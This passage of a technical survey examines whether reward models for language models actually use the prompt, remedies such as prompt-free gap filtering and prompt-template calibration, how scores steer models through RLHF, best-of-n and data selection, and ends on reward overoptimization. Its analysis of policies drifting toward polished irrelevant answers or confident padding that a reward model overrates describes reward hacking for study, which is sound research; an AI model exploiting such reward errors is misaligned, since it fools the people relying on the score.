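If every response in the training data appears with only one prompt, then for any reward model r(x, y) there is a scorer s(y) that ignores the prompt and has the same training loss. Let s(y) be the score that r gives to y with its training prompt. The two models then agree on every training example and can differ only when a response is paired with a different prompt.

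A real network learns features that predict the choice across many pairs rather than memorising individual scores, and a feature of the response alone can lower the loss as much as one that involves the prompt. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes an extreme case. The released code for LoRe, an earlier method, stored each chosen response as a string and each rejected one as a list. This difference in format was enough to tell them apart, and accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59 when the error was corrected. The held-out pairs had the same flaw, so testing on them hadn't exposed the problem.

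Benchmarks can have similar flaws. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that in RewardBench's maths questions, the better answers appear in a box and the worse ones after the heading "# Answer". A scorer could do well on these pairs without using the question.

### Swapping the prompts

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, on two datasets used to train it. For each pair of responses, they compared the score gap under the real prompt with the gaps under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts were still centred on the gap under the real prompt, so the model's preferences came largely from the responses.

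A random prompt usually has nothing to do with either response, so it is unclear what the correct gap between their scores would be. The test also can't detect a change that affects both scores equally. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores responses higher with their own prompts than with random ones, although most of that difference disappeared when they removed the marker at the end of the text. A reward model can therefore give off-topic responses lower scores and still make little use of the prompt when both responses are on topic.

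### Splitting the score in two

To measure this reliance on the responses, Mao and colleagues write the score as a sum:

r(x, y) = prompt-free reward(y) + prompt-related reward(x, y)

The prompt-free reward depends only on the response, and the prompt-related reward is the rest of the total reward. Since preferences depend only on differences in reward, the method splits the reward gap between two responses, A and B. If the full gap for prompt x is Δ(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B) and the prompt-free gap is d, the prompt-related gap is Δ(x) − d.

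If d is defined as the difference between the two responses' average scores over all prompts, a few extreme scores can distort it. Suppose A scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while B scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. A averages 1,000 and B averages 0.999, even though B scores higher on 99.9% of prompts.

Mao and colleagues therefore work with preferences instead of raw scores. They require that the preferences implied by the prompt-related part share no information with the model's prompt-free preferences, and that the prompt-free part contains no information about the prompt. A useless solution also meets these conditions: an infinite prompt-related gap, which always gives the same preference. To rule it out, they look for the solution whose prompt-related preferences have the highest entropy. They prove that the following condition gives such a solution:

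average over x of σ(Δ(x) − d) = 1/2

The remainder after subtracting d must favour neither A nor B on average across prompts, so it gives no reason to choose between them until the prompt is known. In the example with extreme scores, d is about −1, which correctly ranks B above A.

For the earlier pair of texts, the full gap is 2.20 under the first request (60% of cases) and −1.39 under the second (40%). The condition gives a prompt-free gap of d = 0.96, which leaves prompt-related gaps of 1.24 and −2.35. These correspond to probabilities for A of 0.78 and 0.09, with a weighted average of 0.50. A quality scorer trained on the same comparisons would learn a gap of 0.49, so the prompt-free reward isn't quite the same as that scorer's output.

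The average in the condition falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search can find d:

1. Start with the widest possible range. If scores lie between −5 and 5, d lies between −10 and 10.
2. Compute the average at the midpoint. In the example, d = 0 gives 0.62.
3. If the average is above one half, d is too small, so keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise, keep the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough. Ten halvings reduce it to about 0.02.

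The average should give more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced both responses. If a known language model wrote the responses, the team can compute how likely it was to write each one for a given prompt. For other datasets, the team gives the real prompt a fixed weight p and divides the rest among random prompts. The choice of p affects d. At p = 1, only the real prompt counts, so d equals the full gap and the method attributes the model's entire preference to the responses.

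### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues decide which pairs to train on by computing d, the response-only reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, for each sampled pair. A large positive d means the model would favour the chosen response under most prompts. Training on such a pair has little effect if the gap in full reward is already wide, and otherwise may strengthen the response-only preference. When d is small or negative, an update either teaches the model more about the prompt or corrects a response-only preference for the rejected response.

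The rule updates the model only on pairs with d below a threshold. It returns the others to the dataset and reconsiders them a limited number of times. To set the threshold, the team sorts each batch's values of d into two clusters and keeps a moving average of the boundary between them. The method requires no second network, but the model must score each pair under several prompts instead of one.

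The team tested the rule by training a 1-billion-parameter model on two artificial datasets built from SHP. In the first, the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the model quickly learned to score longer responses higher, and it averaged 50.6% on RewardBench. With the new rule, it averaged 55.8%. Both versions scored below 50%, worse than guessing, on safety and on the harder chat comparisons.

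For the second dataset, the team copied half of the SHP pairs, reversed the copies' labels and added a sentence to their prompts. If people had chosen the longer response, the added sentence asked for the shortest possible response, and otherwise for the longest. The same two responses appeared under two prompts with opposite labels, so a model had to use the prompt to fit both. Ordinary training scored 46.4% on RewardBench and the new rule scored 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from ordinary training without the reversed copies. Mao and colleagues explain that their rule favours the original pairs, which are harder to learn. The higher score may therefore come partly from training less on the copies, and RewardBench doesn't show whether the model learned to follow the length instructions.

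A larger experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 300,000 pairs from a public collection. It included RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | RRM | Small prompt-free gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Harder chat | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Safety | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
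| Average | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average rose from 0.66 to 0.75. Both figures are averages over three runs that varied by only a few hundredths, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. When an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on SHP was used to pick the best of 32 responses, the length-adjusted win rate also rose, from 35.8% to 44.7%.

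But the ordinary model was a weak baseline. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 83% with ordinary training of Gemma-2-9B, a different base model, on 70,000 pairs from the same collection. Each pair in RewardBench also comes with only one prompt, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model uses the prompt more.

Mao and colleagues' main caveat is that the true score may not be the sum of a prompt-free and a prompt-related reward. If length helps in an explanation but hurts in a summary, its effect depends on the prompt, and no fixed prompt-free reward can capture it. They therefore use only the prompt-free gap to guide training, and don't use the prompt-related reward as a score. In a simulation where the score was a product of length and fit to the prompt, the estimated gaps were inaccurate, but most pairs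 with a shorter chosen response still had the smaller values, so the rule would still have favoured the pairs that counteract the length bias.

### Asking for a different style

A more direct test keeps the responses fixed and changes the prompt so that a different response becomes the right one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 such sets, drawn from chat, writing, reasoning and safety tasks. Each set has four responses to one task that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt intended to make it the best of the four. In one set about armed robbery, a short, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one fits a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Every prompt also has two paraphrases.

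This design gives exact baselines for a scorer that ignores the prompt. Such a scorer ranks the four responses the same way every time, so its top-ranked response is correct for one prompt in four. When the correct response is compared with each of the other three, it wins three comparisons if it is ranked first, two if second, one if third and none if last. Across the four prompts, that is 6 wins out of 12, or 50%. Consistency is the share of cases where all three wordings of a prompt give the same ranking.

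| Scorer | Correct in pairs | Correct best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any scorer that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar reward model) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |

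Of the 24 configurations, the one in the second row did best on pairs and the one in the third row did best on best of four. These scorers clearly use the prompt, but they miss the requested style about half the time. A scorer can also react to the wrong parts of a prompt. Rewording the request changed the Skywork model's ranking in 42% of cases.

The benchmark covers only style, and language models wrote all its prompts and responses. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the data by hand, but some prompts may still suit more than one response, so the highest achievable score could be below 100%. The open reward model that Pitis and colleagues tested did much better with short explicit criteria, so part of the difficulty may be working out which style a described situation calls for.

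### Prompt-template bias

A reward model can also learn to favour a format regardless of what the prompt asks for. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues trace this to the prompt offset, c(x), which the loss does not constrain. Because the network reads the prompt and response as one text, it may base the offset on features shared by all the recorded responses to a prompt. If every response to a request for a technical article is a technical article, the offset can become a bonus for that format.

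Both responses in each training comparison have the requested format, so the bonus cancels out and the comparisons don't reveal it. But during optimisation, a policy may answer a request for an advertisement with a technical article. If the bonus for technical articles is larger, the article can score higher than an advertisement would.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 examples covering 20 formats. Given a request for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the model scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15). Their remedy, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds an output that uses only the prompt to predict the average score of its responses. An extra loss term penalises the squared difference between this prediction and each response's score, and the team subtracts the prediction from each score before training a policy.

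With this method, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the technical article −5.76. The method subtracts the same amount from the score of every response to the prompt, so the subtraction can't explain the new order. The extra loss term must have changed what the network learned.

The remedy lowered accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions from 89.7% to 74.0%, though it raised accuracy on safety and reasoning by about three points each. Policies trained with the corrected rewards scored higher on a reading test (31.6%, up from 29.5%) but lower on MT-Bench, which tests conversation (2.98, down from 3.09). A version that also corrects for length raised the MT-Bench score to 3.67. The team acknowledges that the extra terms reduce the reward model's accuracy and don't guarantee that it will correctly rank responses in unrequested formats.

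### Adding responses to other prompts

Another remedy is to include comparisons that a prompt-free score can't get right. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, create such comparisons from ordinary web pages. They cut each text in two and treat the opening as the prompt and the continuation as the chosen response. The continuations of the other texts in the batch are the rejected responses. For a batch of B texts, the main loss is

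L = average over i and j ≠ i of −log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − r(xᵢ, yⱼ))

Take two texts and a scorer that ignores the prompt, and let D = s(y₁) − s(y₂). After the first opening, y₁ should win, which costs −log σ(D). After the second, y₂ should win, which costs −log σ(−D). The average is

−½ log [σ(D) · (1 − σ(D))]

The product in brackets is at most ¼, which it reaches when D = 0, so the loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69, the loss from guessing. In a larger batch, each pair of texts is still compared once in each direction, so the same limit applies. Unless there are ties, the scorer picks the right continuation exactly half the time, however well it judges writing. To do better, it has to use how well the continuation matches the opening.

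Fan and colleagues trained on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, with no human labels. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose by up to 7.7 points on average and by 16.1 points on maths. These gains are relative to the same network with an untrained output layer, so they don't show how much the method would add to a reward model already trained on human preferences.

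The rejected continuations have to be hard to tell from the true one, because a continuation on a different subject teaches the model little beyond recognising the topic. When the team cut texts only at the ends of sentences, the gain was just 0.8 points. Allowing cuts in mid-sentence raised it to 7.7. The team attributes the larger gain to batches that more often contained neighbouring passages from the same source. Batch size also mattered, as the gain rose from 1.0 point with batches of 8 texts to 7.7 with batches of 32.

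A model trained on these comparisons learns more about relevance than about quality. Every rejected continuation is the true continuation of a different opening, so the data doesn't directly show which of two relevant responses people would prefer.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues reward a response for revealing what the user asked. They train a decoder on 20,000 prompts, with four responses each, to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. The quirks of individual responses should average out, leaving what the four have in common, which should reflect the prompt. The decoder's squared error, e, then measures how poorly a response matches its prompt.

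The team used GPT-4o-mini to make 300 good responses either longer or more flattering. The decoder's error was lower on the original in 87.7% of cases. But the error did no better than chance, at 48.7%, at distinguishing responses that people had chosen from those they had rejected. Both responses usually address the prompt, so the error can only supplement human preferences.

The error enters the reward model's loss with a weight k:

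L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k · [e(chosen) − e(rejected)])

If the chosen response matches the prompt better, the added term is negative and the reward gap must grow further to reach the same loss. If it matches less well, the term is positive and the model learns less from the pair. In theory, this amounts to subtracting k · e from the reward that ordinary training would find.

With Gemma-2-9B, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above RRM's 85.9%. With the 2-billion-parameter version, it rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%.

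A smaller test gives more direct evidence of whether the models use the prompt. The team lengthened about 100 helpful responses in two ways, once on topic and once with slight digressions. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic version higher only 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the new model. The new model also scored longer and shorter versions of the same response higher nearly equally often, while the ordinary one favoured one of the two lengths in about three-quarters of cases.

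### Filtering out irrelevant features

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove irrelevant features without naming them in advance. Their network splits its hidden state into two lists of numbers and computes the reward from the first list only. One loss term limits how much information the first list can hold, and another requires the two lists together to reproduce the hidden state. A further output predicts people's choices from the second list, and training changes the network so that these predictions fail.

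The team tested the method by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected responses. Compared with training on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, while the new model lost 1.7. Without the artificial phrase, the method improved accuracy on this dataset from 70.6% to 72.3%.

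The reason this works is unclear. The phrase predicts the labels in the altered data, and nothing in the loss terms marks it as irrelevant. Pushing predictive information out of the second list could even move the phrase into the first. The limit on the first list's information may explain the result, but nothing in the method specifically favours the prompt. The method could remove some response-only biases and still leave a model that makes little use of the prompt.

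### When a response-only preference is justified

A good reward model should have a nonzero prompt-free reward. If two responses solve the same equation and one makes an arithmetic error, the correct one is better under almost every prompt that could have produced both. Fluent writing is also better than garbled text under most prompts. For such pairs, a large prompt-free gap may be what people want, although Mao and colleagues treat it as a sign of prejudice.

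Asking people to compare the same two responses under several prompts would be the clearest way to separate a justified preference from a bias. If people keep choosing the same response, the reward model should too. Mao and colleagues' prompt swaps include no such human judgements, so they measure how much the model relies on the responses, but not how much of that reliance is wrong.

Controlled edits can identify particular biases. If two versions of a response differ only in length or in a stock opening phrase, a strong preference for one is hard to justify unless the prompt calls for it. Comparing how several reward models score the same responses can also identify biases. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its family. For instance, reward models built on Tulu score Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama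 or Qwen do. The quality of the responses can't explain this difference, because all the reward models scored the same ones.

A close match to the prompt can also be the wrong goal. When a user asks for help with something dangerous, a refusal may look less relevant than a full answer, although it is the better response. Lu and colleagues switch off their extra term for the 7% of pairs where the chosen response matches the prompt much less closely than the rejected one. Even so, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one.

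## How a score steers a language model or a choice of training data

Developers can use a score to train a policy, pick the best of several responses, choose training documents, or label the text a model learns from. In the ideal case, all four uses raise the probability of high-scoring text relative to a starting distribution. They differ in how much weight the score gets and in whether there is a request that the score can override.

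### The RLHF objective and its solution

For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy p that maximises

J(p) = E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses y drawn from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on the policy's divergence from the reference model, p_ref. This divergence is the average of log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] over the policy's responses.

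Without the KL penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, because giving any probability to a lower-scoring one would reduce the average score. A chatbot asked for a poem would write the same one every time. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

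*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best policy when the penalty is included. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

J(p) = E[r(x, y) − τ log (p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))]

Now define a new distribution,

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(x, y) and putting the result into the objective makes p_ref cancel:

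J(p) = τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is p*.

For two responses to the same prompt, the solution means that

p*(A | x) / p*(B | x) = [p_ref(A | x) / p_ref(B | x)] · exp([r(x, A) − r(x, B)]/τ)

In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the exponential of the score difference between responses A and B equals the odds that people prefer A to B. If they prefer A 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and RLHF at τ = 1 multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 4. At τ = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Adding an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt has no effect, because it multiplies every response's weight and the normalizer Z(x) by the same factor.

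Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/τ) as the evidence. They distinguish RLHF failures in which the reward defines the wrong target from those in which training doesn't reach the target.

Training usually stops short of p*. The network may be unable to represent p* exactly, and PPO runs for a limited number of steps and limits how far the policy moves at each one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen divergence. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that penalising the policy token by token restricts it too much. The formula therefore predicts the direction in which training moves the policy better than it predicts the trained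 policy's exact probabilities.

### Picking the best of n responses

Best-of-n selection applies a reward without changing the language model's weights. It samples n responses from the reference model, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the resulting distribution for the case where no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a response from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

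p_n(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

The chance that best-of-n returns a response y is the chance that none of the n samples scores higher than y, minus the chance that they all score lower. If each sample has a 1% chance of being the top-scoring response, best-of-16 returns that response 15% of the time and best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had stated as its exact value. This bound is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. But if a model can produce only two outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among the n samples, as is typical of long responses.

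They also prove that best-of-n beats a single response from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the same reward. This limit is 80% for four samples and 94% for sixteen, so most of the improvement in win rate comes from the first few samples.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so raising the top score from 1 to 100 doesn't change which response it picks. In the RLHF solution, the same change would make that response far more common. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a version that also uses the size of the differences, picking one of the n samples with probability proportional to exp(r/τ). The divergence between its output distribution and p* shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

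Low temperatures require many more samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 with about 140 samples at τ = 0.5, but only with about 550,000 at τ = 0.1. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) connects ordinary best-of-n to the RLHF solution in the limit of very long outputs, but in that limit n grows exponentially with output length. With a practical number of samples, both methods favor higher-scoring outputs but produce different distributions.

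Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n's reliance on rank. Earlier theoretical work measured a reward model by its squared error and a policy by its average true reward, and found best-of-n suboptimal. They argue that neither measure suits rewards learned from comparisons, whose scale is arbitrary. They measure how often the reward model misorders two typical responses, and how often the selected response beats one from the reference model. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal if n is chosen well. A very large n can still do harm, because the sample is more likely to include unusual responses that the reward model overrates.

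### Choosing documents as a form of RLHF

A quality scorer can apply the same exponential weights to existing documents. Wettig and colleagues drew each document in their corpus with probability proportional to exp(s/τ). At τ = 2, a document that scores 2 points above another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. As τ approaches 0, the selection contains only the top-rated documents, and as τ grows, it approaches a random sample.

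They argue that training on such a sample approximates pretraining on the whole corpus and then applying RLHF with s as the reward. The argument compares the best possible result of each procedure:

1. Pretrain a model on everything, which gives a distribution over documents, p_D(y). Then apply RLHF with p_D as the reference model and no prompt. By the formula for p*, the best policy is proportional to p_D(y) · exp(s(y)/τ).
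2. Let q(y) be the distribution from which the corpus came. Drawing documents in proportion to exp(s/τ) changes it to one proportional to q(y) · exp(s(y)/τ). Ordinary language-model training maximises the average log probability of the training text, so its best result is a model that matches this new distribution.

If the corpus is large and the pretrained model fits it well, p_D is close to q and the two results are nearly the same. The temperature used for sampling then plays the same role as the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF.

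The equivalence also requires both models to reach their optimum. A model that is too small or has too little training can only approximate p*, and the two procedures lead to different approximations. As the derivation of p* shows, RLHF minimises KL(p ‖ p*), which is large when the policy produces text that is rare under p*. Ordinary training on the selected documents minimises the reverse, KL(p* ‖ p), which is large when the model gives little probability to text that is common under p*. Ordinary training therefore pushes a limited model to cover all of the selected documents, while RLHF may lead a limited policy to cover only part of the text that is common under p*.

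Wettig and colleagues also departed from the ideal sampling scheme by selecting 30 billion of 260 billion tokens without replacement, so no document could be drawn twice, whatever its score. They scaled the ratings to have a standard deviation of 1. If the ratings were normally distributed and all documents had the same length, sampling with replacement would draw a document 3 standard deviations above the mean about 0.5 times on average at a temperature of τ = 2, and about 1.4 times at τ = 1. Forbidding repeats therefore makes more difference at the lower temperature. If they had selected the whole corpus, the scores would not have affected which documents the model learned from.

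Quality scores could still affect the order of training data when they aren't used to select it. Wettig and colleagues took a random sample of 30 billion tokens and sorted it roughly by required expertise. Training from low to high expertise raised average accuracy on ten tasks by 0.6 points over a shuffled order, and training from high to low raised it by 0.5. Since opposite orders gave almost the same gain, these results give little evidence of which order is better.

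The selection also kept each of the seven sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, at its original share of the corpus, so documents competed only with others from the same source. A high rating for writing style could favor one book over another, but could not increase the share of books at the expense of code. Adding a constant to every score from one source would not change the selection, just as adding a constant to the reward for every response to one prompt has no effect in RLHF. The equivalence can therefore hold at most within each source.

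Rescaling the ratings also means that the temperature no longer has a fixed relationship to the judge's preferences. At τ = 2, a document two standard deviations above the mean has 7.4 times the weight of one two standard deviations below, regardless of how often the judge would prefer it. Wettig and colleagues didn't train a model with the RLHF procedure, so their experiments don't test how close the two results would be.

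### Using a quality score when there is a prompt

Suppose a developer uses a quality scorer as the reward for a policy that answers prompts. The best policy is then

p*(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · exp(s(y)/τ)

The prompt appears only in p_ref(y | x), so only that term favours a relevant answer. Suppose the reference model gives a relevant but plain answer 90% of the time and an irrelevant but polished one 10% of the time. The scorer gives the plain answer 0 and the polished one 3.

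| Method | Share of irrelevant answers |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% |
| RLHF solution, τ = 3 | 23% |
| RLHF solution, τ = 1 | 69% |
| RLHF solution, τ = 0.5 | 98% |
| Best of 4 | 34% |
| Best of 16 | 81% |

At a temperature of τ = 1, a 3-point lead in score gives the irrelevant answer a weight of 0.10 × e³, or 2.01, against 0.90 for the relevant one. The irrelevant answer becomes the more common one once its lead exceeds τ × ln(0.90 / 0.10), or about 2.2τ, so a 3-point lead is enough at any temperature below about 1.37. Best-of-n would give the same shares with a lead of 0.03 points as with a lead of 3.

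With a better reference model, the irrelevant answer still comes to dominate, but at a lower τ. If it starts at 0.1% instead of 10%, its share is 29% at τ = 0.5 and 99% at τ = 0.25. Repeated training also increases its share. In the original example, a policy trained at τ = 3 gives the irrelevant answer 23% of the time. If the developer makes this policy the new reference model and trains again at τ = 3, the share rises to 45%.

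The KL penalty applies to any text that is improbable under the reference model, whether or not it is relevant. A brilliant answer that the reference model would rarely give receives the same penalty as an irrelevant one with the same probability. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the reward defines the wrong target, so training that gets closer to that target produces worse answers.

A reward model that receives the prompt can change the target. If it scored the irrelevant answer 3 points below the relevant one instead of 3 points above, the irrelevant answer's share at τ = 1 would be 0.6%, and a lower temperature would reduce it further. A reward model that makes little use of the prompt protects less against irrelevant answers.

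When a score is used to select training data, there is no user request for it to override. Suppose a corpus consists of 90% plain documents that score 0 and 10% polished ones that score 3. By the same calculation as before, sampling at τ = 3 raises the polished share of the new model's training data to 23%. Each document stays intact, so its sentences still follow from those before them, and the model can still learn to continue a text relevantly.

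Data selection can discard useful material that scores low. At τ = 0.5, 98% of the sample would be polished, so the model would train on very little of what the plain documents contained. Wettig and colleagues found that models trained on only the top-rated documents predicted held-out text worse than a model trained on a random sample.

Some documents contain requests, such as the questions on forum pages. A polished reply that misses the question could raise a page's score, and the model would learn from more replies like it. But the scores would only be used to select among pages that people wrote, whereas a policy in RLHF can learn to produce new text that the scorer overrates.

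### Showing the score to the model

Developers can label low-scoring text instead of discarding it. They put a quality label before each piece of training text, and the model learns what text follows each label. When they use the model, they supply the high-quality label.

By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned this perfectly generates text according to

p(y | good) ∝ p(y) · P(good | y)

This resembles the RLHF solution, with P(good | y) in place of exp(r/τ). If every text above a threshold is labeled good and every other text bad, the resulting distribution is the same as with filtering. But the model also learns from the text that filtering would discard, which may contain facts or vocabulary useful elsewhere.

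In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared labels directly with filtering and exponential weights. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. The models had to avoid offensive language, avoid personal information such as email addresses, or write Python code that follows a style guide. Automatic tools scored each sentence or line of code, which then got a marker for good or bad.

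The labels gave the best overall trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and keeping general ability. With labels, the average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Filtering also reduced unwanted text well, and did best on code style, but it lowered general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. On a test of writing working code, filtering and exponential weights matched or beat labels.

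Weighting each segment's loss by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β acts as a temperature, reduced unwanted text only slightly and noticeably lowered the model's general ability. Exponential weights are never zero, so a model trained with them still learns to imitate some offensive text. This matters when the aim is to avoid such text altogether, but much less when the aim is to train on more educational documents. The result therefore doesn't show that QuRating, which applies the same kind of weights through sampling, is a poor method.

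Korbak and colleagues also found that labels worked better when used throughout pretraining than when added in later fine-tuning. On personal information, the score for unwanted text was 0.0013 with labels from the start, compared with 0.0018 when the team trained a model normally on half of the data and then fine-tuned it with feedback on 1.6 billion tokens.

### Introspective X Training

In *Introspective X Training*, released in May 2026, Cui and colleagues use labels to improve general ability rather than to suppress unwanted text. A language model rates each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. It then derives an overall grade from 1 to 5 and writes a critique of one or two sentences. The method converts the grade into one of five labels, from low to high, and puts the label before the document as ordinary text. Another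 version uses the critique instead.

The team trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labelling only the maths and code documents. It averaged 48.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training on the same data. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 50.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but fell from 58.1% to 56.1% on ARC-Challenge.

In another experiment, the team continued training a model that had already seen 95 billion tokens. Adding labels to the maths and code documents, about 15% of the data, raised the average score from 46.8% to 53.1%. Labelling the other 85% as well raised it only to 53.2%. Critiques on the maths and code documents gave an average of 55.7%, but accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was about 5 points lower than with labels.

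The benefit depends on supplying a label when the model is used. In the experiments on separate maths and code datasets, a model trained with labels but used without one performed about as well as an ordinary model. The team also tried the labels on ordinary models, which showed that the gain does not come merely from adding a word such as "high" to the prompt. The method reached the same accuracy as ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less compute, including the compute used by the judge.

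Results were more mixed for a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on trillions of tokens. The team trained this model further on a maths dataset for the first two benchmarks below and on a code dataset for the other two.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| + ordinary training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
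| + training with labels | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| + ordinary training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| + training with labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Labels beat ordinary training in seven of the eight comparisons. But further training on the maths data made a model already trained on 18 trillion tokens worse at maths, although labels reduced the decline. On code, the same model gained 11 points on HumanEval and lost about 4 on MBPP. Critiques also did worse than ordinary training on MBPP. Cui and colleagues blamed criteria designed for general text, which don't measure whether code is correct or efficient.

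Gains were smaller in supervised fine-tuning, where the average rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. The team attributes the smaller gains to the data already being heavily curated. On one of these datasets, deriving the labels from pairwise comparisons instead of single grades raised the average by another 0.7 points.

At this stage, the judge rates a whole conversation, including the user's request, so the label can reflect whether the answer is relevant. But the judge's criteria don't mention relevance, so a high label doesn't guarantee it.

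Cui and colleagues compare their method only with ordinary training on the same documents. They didn't use the judge's grades to filter or resample the data, so their results don't show whether labelling text by quality works better than selecting it by quality.

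## What goes wrong when a reward model is the target

A reward model can rank most pairs of responses correctly and still make a poor target. The highest-scoring of many responses tends to be good, but it also tends to be one that the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the policy gradually shifts toward responses unlike any that people compared.

### How selection finds errors

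Suppose the quality of a language model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. This reward model picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the average quality of responses with a given score. When both means are 0, it is

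average quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

In this example the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 2 is on average only 1 point better than a typical response, and the other point is error.

Now suppose that one response in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model mistakenly rewards, such as pages of confident padding. These responses have a quality of −2 but score 10. The table gives the averages for the response that best-of-n selection returns.

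| Responses sampled (n) | Score, random error only | Quality, random error only | Score, with the rare flaw | Quality, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.62 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −0.42 |

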